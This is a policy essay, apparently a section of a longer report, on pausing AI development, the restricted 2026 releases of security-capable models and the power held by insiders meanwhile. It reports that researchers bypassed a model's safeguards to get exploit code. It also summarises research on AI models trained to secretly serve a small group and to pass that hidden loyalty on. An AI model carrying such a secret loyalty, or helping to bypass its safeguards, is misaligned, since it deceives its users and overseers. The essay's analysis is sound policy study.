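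Gan's model also differs from Bostrom's on when to pause. If research productivity is constant, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the very start, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. An early pause works best because what researchers learn protects every later system, and because the developer waits while its AI is still fairly harmless. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a late pause means spending more time with a system that is already dangerous. If research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful, the best time to start the pause moves to the ninth month. The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends on whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

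If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe, because the developer takes the same steps but spends longer at each level while a dangerous system is running. In that case, one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, which reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

A monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. Gan's ceiling allows a risk of about 4.8 per cent a month, and a developer that ran exactly that risk for 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. His plan has a much lower chance because the monthly risk stays far below the ceiling for most of the time.

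The figures of 57, 0.57 and 0.69 depend on judgements such as how quickly computing power grows, but not on the 75 per cent estimate, since Gan scales the ceiling with the overall danger. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys the rules, that assessors can measure the monthly danger, and that the danger ends once the final system is complete. The second assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because nobody can yet measure a catastrophe risk to within a few percentage points.

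### Whose lives and wishes count

Bostrom's results have attracted more criticism than the others, mostly because of what he chose to maximise. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes the gamble of building superintelligence. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery, but a patient can refuse surgery, whereas most people would have no say in whether superintelligence is built.

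Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He is also dismayed that Bostrom, who became known for arguing that future generations matter enormously, leaves them out of the model.

Several readers made similar points in an online discussion of the paper, arguing that people alive now care about their children and about humanity's survival, so a calculation of their interests can't ignore the future. Bostrom replied that he considers it reasonable to hold that only existing people matter, though he doesn't hold that view all things considered, and that it is worth working out what each of several reasonable views implies. He added that voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. His critics answered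 that giving future people little weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

Even a limited concern for the future lengthens the wait a lot. In the case with a 3.3-year wait, if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make extinction less likely, they could wait about ten and a half years. The risk at launch would then fall from 7.5 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

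Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion than Bostrom. They ask what a benevolent planner would do for humankind if AI could either make everyone extremely rich or cause extinction. The planner would spend a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to build such AI at all unless the risk could be eliminated. The main reason is that they cap how much wealth can improve life at any moment, so great riches can't make up for extinction. Without that cap, the planner might accept the gamble. In Bostrom's basic model, by contrast, value grows in proportion to years lived, so 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40.

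Averages can also hide unequal outcomes. Bostrom notes that p can stand for the expected share of people who die. His basic calculation would then give the same result for a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies and a certainty that half of them do. Many people would see a moral difference between a risk that everyone shares and a plan that sacrifices half of humanity for the rest, especially if the people who choose the plan expect to survive.

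### Access and power during the wait

The models include some of the good that AI can do before full release. Koh and Sanguanmoo count society's gains at every level below the cap, Gan counts services to customers, and Bostrom considers what happens if medicine improves before the launch. But each model adds up the benefits for society as a whole and doesn't distinguish between approved users and everyone else, unlike a game model in which defenders get a capability before attackers do. The models also leave out who holds power while most people wait. Bostrom lists coups among the ways a pause could go wrong, but his equations don't include that danger.

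The stopping rule shows how much these omissions could matter. Suppose medical researchers can use the system during the wait, and their discoveries raise everyone's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 50 years. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and g at 0.3, the best wait increases from 3.3 to 4 years. Bostrom doubts that such a large improvement would come quickly, since new treatments need long trials.

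Now suppose instead that each year of restricted access carries a chance c that insiders use the system to seize lasting control. If this is as bad for everyone as death, and full release would end the danger, c simply adds to the yearly risk of dying before the launch:

p ≤ (m₀ + c − m₁) / (g + m₀ + c)

With c at 2 per cent a year, the best wait falls from 3.3 years to about 18 months. At 5 per cent, it falls to less than two weeks.

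## Restricted releases in 2026, what they achieved and how long they lasted

In 2026, several developers tried something close to an interim period. They gave models that were very good at finding security flaws in software to selected defenders, either before releasing them to the public or instead of doing so. The companies chose these restrictions themselves, unlike those the US government imposed in June. The results show how much defenders can do with early access and how soon other people have similar models.

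### Giving defenders a head start

A model that can find software flaws can help companies repair them and criminals exploit them. Defenders gain nothing if the developer withholds the model from everyone, but attackers gain at the same time as defenders if it is released to everyone. Differential access is meant to improve on both options by giving defenders priority.

The developer should put tighter restrictions on more dangerous capabilities. It can promote fairly harmless capabilities, for example by subsidising their use in hospitals. For more dangerous ones, it can check users' identities and monitor what they do. It can deny everyone the most dangerous capabilities by default, with a few exceptions.

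The choice also depends on the defender. A company that makes an operating system protects a billion people when it fixes a flaw, and it has staff who can keep a powerful model secure. A hospital is just as important to its patients, but it may have nobody who could use the model. An approved security firm could use the model to test the hospital's systems, so the hospital would benefit without having access.

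### A race between patches and attacks

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a game in *The Oracle's Gambit*. The developer first decides how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers do. A defender and an attacker then race to fix or exploit the same flaws. Each attempts one step a week, and their chance of success depends on the model they have.

The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker can also study a published patch to work out what it fixes.

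A step that has probability κ of succeeding each week takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up these times for a single flaw gives a simplified version of the race. The table uses the game's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model at the centre of the 2026 restrictions, and for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. In the table, anyone without Mythos Preview has Opus 4.6.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
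|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the new model to both sides saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3, so the attacker's lead doubles. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit. Users who haven't installed the patch by then will still be exposed.

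In the full game, the developer weighs the damage from attacks against a penalty for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and 12 weeks with one. The 24-week head start made attacks about a fifth less frequent than an immediate public release. Landolt and colleagues also repeated the one-flaw calculation for four successive model upgrades, drawing the models' capabilities at random 150 times for each. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of draws.

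Those percentages are less certain than they look, because the capability figures are GPT-5.1's estimates. The model played five security experts, who read test results and estimated how often each model being assessed would succeed at each step. The random draws varied the figures only about as much as the five simulated experts disagreed, and those experts probably share GPT-5.1's mistakes.

The figure of 168 days is even less certain because it depends on the loss from delay, which nobody can observe. Landolt and colleagues set the loss from each week of delay at a twentieth of the damage from one week's attack on a completely unprotected flaw. They picked this value from the range in which an intermediate head start is best.

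The basic point holds without exact numbers because defenders have more steps to complete. But the game has one defender, who always gets the model, and one attacker, who never gets an equally good one during the head start. In 2026, most defenders didn't have the model, and rival developers were catching up.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

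Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes who received the model instead. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

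Partners used the model through hosted services, so Anthropic kept the weights and could withdraw access. The restriction was meant to be temporary. Anthropic said it eventually wanted its users to be able to deploy models of this class at scale, but it first had to develop safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

This exit condition depended on the model's safeguards, so the restriction could end while most of the software flaws were still open, or continue long after defenders had fixed them. Anthropic set no date and no public test, and would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

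Anthropic benefits from a reputation for having the most powerful model, so outside tests of its claims were valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview expert-level security tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

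The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside the network, but not that it could attack well-defended ones. Many real organisations are weakly defended, so the result was still a good reason for caution.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had perhaps the clearest success. Its engineers had earlier fixed 22 security flaws that Opus 4.6 helped to find. With an early version of Mythos Preview, they fixed 271 in a single Firefox release, according to an announcement quoted by security expert Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*.

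According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of these flaws, but that no team could have found so many so quickly. The model's advantage was therefore mostly speed and cost. A government with excellent hackers may already have known about some of the flaws. Restricting the model mainly prevented attackers who couldn't find such flaws unaided from using it to find new ones cheaply.

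Mozilla could move fast because it controls the browser's code and ships the updates itself. Progress elsewhere was much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the limit on progress was now checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them.

Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were serious. Human experts, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

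Anthropic gave three explanations. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already overloaded with poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the restriction was working. Anthropic's public count of reported flaws, which covers all levels of severity, has since become more informative. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated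 vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about 3 patches a day. The 90-day period can't explain most of the difference, because every flaw in the May column was at least 164 days old by November. Even if all 629 patches Anthropic knew of had gone to those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of them.

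The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some patches go unnoticed and some reports were mistaken. Anthropic sent 1,129 of the early reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request. The count also includes flaws that other Claude models found. Still, a head start helps only if defenders can use it, and open-source maintainers needed more people and better patch-writing tools at least as much as they needed time.

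A model on general release seems to have helped more with patching flaws quickly. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was also available to the public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes their speed to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. These flaws may have been easier or less serious, so the comparison doesn't show that the weaker model was better for defence. But it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many defenders benefit from models that anyone can use.

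### Who was left out

Most of the first partners were large technology companies. In June, Anthropic invited 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, telecoms and health care. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. CTV News' *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners* reports that the invitations would bring the total to about 200.

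Two hundred organisations can protect far more people than they employ. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a school without access to Mythos Preview becomes safer when it installs the update. But Microsoft can't fix the program that a contractor wrote for the school ten years ago. For that, the school would need its own access or a security firm willing to help, and schools with the oldest software often have the smallest budgets.

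The restriction also affected people with no interest in security. Mythos Preview was a general model with the highest scores of its time on a range of programming tests. Anthropic restricted the whole model because some of its abilities were dangerous, so a scientist who wanted help with data analysis had to use a weaker one. Many of these people couldn't have afforded to use Mythos Preview much anyway, since it cost $125 per million output tokens.

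### Thirteen days for Gemini 4 Argon

In July, Google limited a smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners without publishing how it chose them or when others would get the model, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September, it launched the Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes as a way to give its advanced models to selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

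On 30 September, Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Members of the Fairwind Program received a version without safeguards against cyberattacks. Before a wider release, Google wanted to adjust the safeguards using feedback from early testers, strengthen those against biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, and take part in the US government's voluntary scheme for early access to models (Zorz, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026).

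Google gave no date for a general launch when it began the phased rollout of Gemini 4 Argon, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model, though at first they had to pay.

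Thirteen days is too short for much repair work. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks to patch on average, and users then have to install the patches. One early result was a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. The flaw exposed patients' personal information, and earlier models had missed it. Google did not say whether anyone had fixed it.

The pause makes more sense as a final test of the safeguards. Defenders also kept an advantage after the pause ended, because the public version has safeguards against cyberattacks, the model's most dangerous use, and the defenders' version does not. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google added hundreds of partners to the Fairwind Program on the day of the general release.

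Argon also cost much less than Mythos Preview. Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of November, and planned to double both prices afterwards. Even the doubled prices are less than a sixth of what Anthropic's partners had to pay once their free use ran out.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic made a similar change. On 6 October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access and moved the existing Glasswing partners into one of those levels. Security teams could apply to join. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable is on general release with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

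This restricts the public much less than the April arrangement did. A scientist or a shopkeeper can use the strongest model for almost everything, and only people who need the blocked abilities have to apply. It also gives approved users a lasting advantage that doesn't depend on a date. Supporters of the two-step view could therefore treat each dangerous ability separately, as Dean Ball expected, instead of holding back whole models.

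But this arrangement depends more on safeguards than the first one did, because an attacker who had no access to Mythos Preview can use a Fable account to try many times to get a dangerous answer. If the safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 63 per cent. Anthropic can make this much harder by closing the account after a few suspicious requests, though the attacker can open another.

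Strict safeguards will also block some honest users, such as a small company testing its own website. The company can apply for the other version, but it may lack the staff to show that it qualifies.

| Model | Restriction begins | Who gets the restricted model | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Later models with safeguards |
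| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | Governments and trusted partners | No release date at the announcement |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Fairwind members, without cyber safeguards | The model with safeguards, after 13 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Approved security and biomedical organisations | Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards, on the same day |

### How long the head start lasted

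Fable 5.2 came out 216 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the public waited at most about seven months for a model of that class. Anthropic's lead over its rivals was shorter. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, equalling Mythos Preview's April score. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates these results to 13 May, 36 days after Anthropic's announcement. That is about a fifth of the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated.

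Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equal. A model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Anthropic had also improved Mythos Preview in the meantime. AISI reports that in the same tests the newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. So OpenAI had probably come close to Anthropic's April model but not to its latest.

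Defenders can keep their head start after a rival builds a similar model if the rival restricts the same capability, but every developer near the frontier has to do the same. Otherwise, users who want the capability will go to whichever company has the weakest safeguards, and a careful company will lose customers without protecting anyone.

Open-weight models are a harder limit on restricted releases, because nobody can restrict them after release. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in general performance in July, less than four months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but this doesn't show that it was as good at finding security flaws. Estimates of the usual lag range from a few months for the best open models to as much as a year for those that run on a home computer.

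A head start of 168 days from 7 April would have ended on 22 September. If open models were six months behind, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level about two weeks later. If they were four months behind, they would have done so in early August, while many defenders were still writing patches.

Copying, theft and controls on chips can change this lag. Developers can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, which is difficult while only 200 organisations can use the better model and much easier after its general release. A restricted release can therefore lengthen the lag as well as make use of it. Safeguards like those on Fable also help, because a copier can't collect answers the model refuses to give, but the copy may still become better at programming in general, and so at finding flaws.

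Theft could end the head start at once, at least over the thief. Someone who steals a partner's password can use the model only until the developer notices and closes the account, but someone who steals the weights can keep them for good and publish them. Adding partners creates more passwords to steal, but the weights can stay in the same few data centres. This is one reason to expand access through hosted services, and it makes protecting the weights essential during any interim period.

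Chip controls limit the computing power that foreign developers can use to catch up. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and computing is all that holds a developer back. Halving its computing power would then delay it by about seven and a half months, a large addition to a head start measured in months. The delay could be shorter if the developer rents chips abroad or copies another company's model. Controls that begin after it has trained a dangerous model come too late.

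### Biology, where a patch can take years

Early access works for software because defenders can have a patch ready in weeks. Amodei warned in the dispute over open weights that defences in biology could take years. If an attack took six months to prepare and a good defence took three years, defenders would need a head start of at least two and a half years, but open models may catch up in less than a year.

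Giving vaccine researchers a model a few months early is still useful, but that alone can't make the later release safe. Developers would have to keep the dangerous ability restricted for much longer or rely on defences that are faster to build, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

How urgent this is depends on how much AI helps untrained people. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use AI and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it.

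Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial provides little evidence about the whole series of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely by the best estimate, but the plausible range, from 0.7 to 2.6 times, includes no benefit.

Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio found a much larger effect when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they did better than experts on most of the tests that experts had also taken. The two results are compatible because someone who knows what to do may still lack the manual skill to do it, and AI may supply the knowledge well before it can make up for the missing skill.

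Both trials used models that are now old. Current models can plan long tasks and correct their own mistakes, so they may help novices more in the laboratory than the 2025 trial suggests. A developer that waits for a trial of its newest model before releasing it may have to wait months, longer than Google's whole restriction on Argon, because people need time to grow cells and repeat failed experiments.

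## Whether a temporary restriction ends, and who gains power while it lasts

Google lifted its own restriction on Gemini 4 Argon after 13 days. Its competitors were close behind, and it would have lost customers by waiting longer. A developer far ahead of everyone else, or a government that controlled the only capable system, would lose much less by waiting and might gain a great deal.

The main danger of a temporary restriction is that it may not end, because the people who have the system usually also judge whether it is safe to share. The system makes them richer and better informed than everyone else, which gives them more influence over that decision and more to lose when the restriction ends. Even someone who sincerely fears that outsiders will misuse the system can find a new reason to wait whenever an old one disappears.

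The advantage can also outlast the restriction. Suppose insiders and outsiders start with equal wealth. The insiders, who have the system, double their wealth every six months, while the outsiders take two years to double theirs. After two years the insiders have eight times as much. If everyone then gets the system and their wealth grows at the same rate, the insiders will still have eight times as much ten years later.

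### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research group Forethought, studies the extreme case, a seizure of power. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow had tanks in the city, but their troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controls those systems needs far fewer people to cooperate.

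Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. First, a head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys the person at the top, so that nobody is left to refuse an illegal order. Second, someone at an AI developer could train a model to secretly serve them while appearing to serve its users. Armed forces and companies would adopt the model, and it could pass the hidden loyalty on to later models it helps build. Third, a few people could have AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others can respond.

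A temporary restriction directly creates the conditions for the third route. It also makes a secret loyalty harder to find, because fewer outsiders can examine the model. The first route depends less on public access, since a government could give its own systems the wrong kind of loyalty even if everyone had a chatbot.

Among other safeguards, Davidson and colleagues propose training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties. For example, a developer whose system is very good at military strategy might give access to the legislature and the courts as well as the president's staff. They also want armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier.

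Sharing the system means more parties could attempt a coup. Suppose one organisation has it, there is a 5 per cent chance that it tries to seize power, and an attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The risk of a successful coup is then 2 per cent. If five organisations have the system and each is as likely to try, the total risk falls only if their ability to resist each other cuts the success rate below 8 per cent. That seems plausible when the parties are a court, a parliament and an army, but less so when they are five companies that all depend on the same government.

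Sharing copies of one model doesn't protect against a secret loyalty, since every copy would have it. That protection requires several developers as well as several users.

The danger of a coup is therefore a strong argument against exclusive access but a weaker one for general release, because a few dozen institutions could check each other while the public waits. However, the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview were not chosen to do this, and Anthropic could cut off any of them. Anthropic's own staff also kept the full model, the inequality Jeremy Howard objected to.

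Better checks could also give the developer far more time to make the system safe, because the best length of wait under the stopping rule depends heavily on the yearly risk of a takeover.

### One Western project or several

Some plans would merge the leading Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson ask whether that would be wise.

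Supporters of a merger think it would end the race between Western companies and reduce the number of times a developer risks catastrophe. If five developers each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 23 per cent. A single project would take the risk only once. But the developers' risks are not fully independent, because they use similar methods. One responsible developer among several could also find a solution to alignment and share it, or produce convincing evidence that the usual training methods fail.

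A single project might not slow the race with China either, because it would show that the United States was fully committed and could persuade China to do the same. Its larger budget would pay for better security, but its models would be more capable and so more worth stealing. Forethought finds the overall effect very unclear, and tentatively guesses that a single project would be bad because it would concentrate power.

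The note warned that reducing access to AI services would disempower the rest of the world, because future systems could let people improve their lives on an unprecedented scale. One critic replied that most capabilities spread anyway and that people can wait a few more years. The critic added that even someone who cares only about concentrated power should worry much more about totalitarianism than about delayed access. The response was that a huge gap in power makes totalitarianism more likely, even if the gap is brief.

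Both sides fear the same outcome, so they disagree mainly about what insiders could do while access is restricted. If rivals can catch up, outsiders lose a few years of benefits. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that in a large intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without planning to. Nobody outside the project could then make it keep a promise to share. Waiting is much less dangerous when several companies are only months apart, as in 2026, than when a single project is years ahead.

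A compromise would centralise only pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The central project could do nothing else, and competing companies would adapt and sell its models. The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying. But its staff would still get each new model first, and somebody would have to make sure they didn't use it for their own ends.

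### The US restrictions of June 2026

The US government became directly involved after Anthropic warned officials about Mythos Preview. A May draft of an executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Donald Trump postponed signing the order, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

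The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom it selects with the government, though news reports generally described the period as a check before public release. The order doesn't limit how long these partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It does tell agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many such defenders had no part in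 the first restricted releases.

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected defenders. Three days later, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it took both versions offline for everyone.

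The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including one from China, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but at least one outside expert agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. He said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the restriction, and called it "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do" if the aim was to beat China (Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers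 during cybersecurity review*). If Stamos is right, the restriction couldn't keep the ability away from attackers, and mainly took a model away from honest users who already had it.

The government next asked OpenAI to slow the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said more mildly that it had told the government about its partners' participation. It objected that this process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and defenders, and said it should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI complied because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks.

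| Model | Restriction began | Who could use it meanwhile | How the restriction ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | Nobody | The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access returned the next day |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June | Nobody at first, then some US organisations from 26 June | The controls also ended on 30 June, but on 9 July only a narrow group of US organisations had access |
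| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | About 20 customers | The administration approved a general release, which began on 9 July |

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, rapid warnings about misuse, and computing power for testing. A Commerce Department centre tested GPT-5.6, and Altman said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part in approving it (Quartz, 2026).

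The public restrictions lasted 19 and 13 days, so a government can end an interim period quickly. But neither company could point to a published condition that would require the government to end it. Congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could have the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight" (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)).

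The power to restrict releases remained after the restrictions ended. The White House finished its framework by 1 August but kept it secret. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

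The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner (2026), writing in Lawfare, described it as a licensing system in all but name. Developers can legally refuse to take part, but Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* points out that refusal could harm their reputation and invite national security scrutiny. After June, developers also knew that the government could take a model off the market within days.

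### Selling widely or keeping rivals out

Developers have a strong reason to end restrictions on their own products, because they earn money from customers. They also have little time before open models catch up. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, a 90-day review would use up half to three-quarters of a closed developer's lead, and a 30-day review would use up a quarter at most.

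Competition can widen access even after a release. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only through its API because it worried about computing capacity. Instead, it kept the model in its more expensive subscriptions from 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model.

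But a developer may earn more by keeping a system to itself than by selling it. Suppose selling it would bring in $20 billion, while using it privately for AI research would put the company six months ahead of its rivals, a lead worth $30 billion. The company would then keep the system, unless a rival was about to sell an equally good one. In that case the lead would disappear and selling would become the better choice.

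This reasoning suggests that a few competing developers would be enough to bring a system to market, because any one of them could sell even if the others held back. They also need revenue, since investors won't pay for ever-larger data centres indefinitely. But the companies might all sell weaker models at a high price and keep their best ones for research, because chips that serve the public can't train the next model at the same time. Customers could have trouble noticing. A single project could do the same without the risk that a rival would sell a better model.

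A company can also restrict what rivals do with a model it sells. AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over covert limits on Fable 5's capabilities, and the company withdrew the limits the day after the model's release (Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Such limits might serve safety, competition or both. If they are secret, a researcher can't tell whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the limits made the model perform worse.

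Government restrictions can protect large companies too. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework, arguing that the secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) says the government had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, although Forlini's sources say some smaller companies attended the August meeting. A large developer can send engineers to Washington to answer questions, as OpenAI did, while a company with 20 employees may not know whether its next model needs a review.

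Large developers therefore want short reviews for their own models but may welcome long ones for newcomers. The government can also acquire a commercial interest. When GPT-5.6 came out, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. A government that owned part of one developer and approved every other developer's releases would profit from delaying that developer's rivals.

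### How earlier restrictions ended

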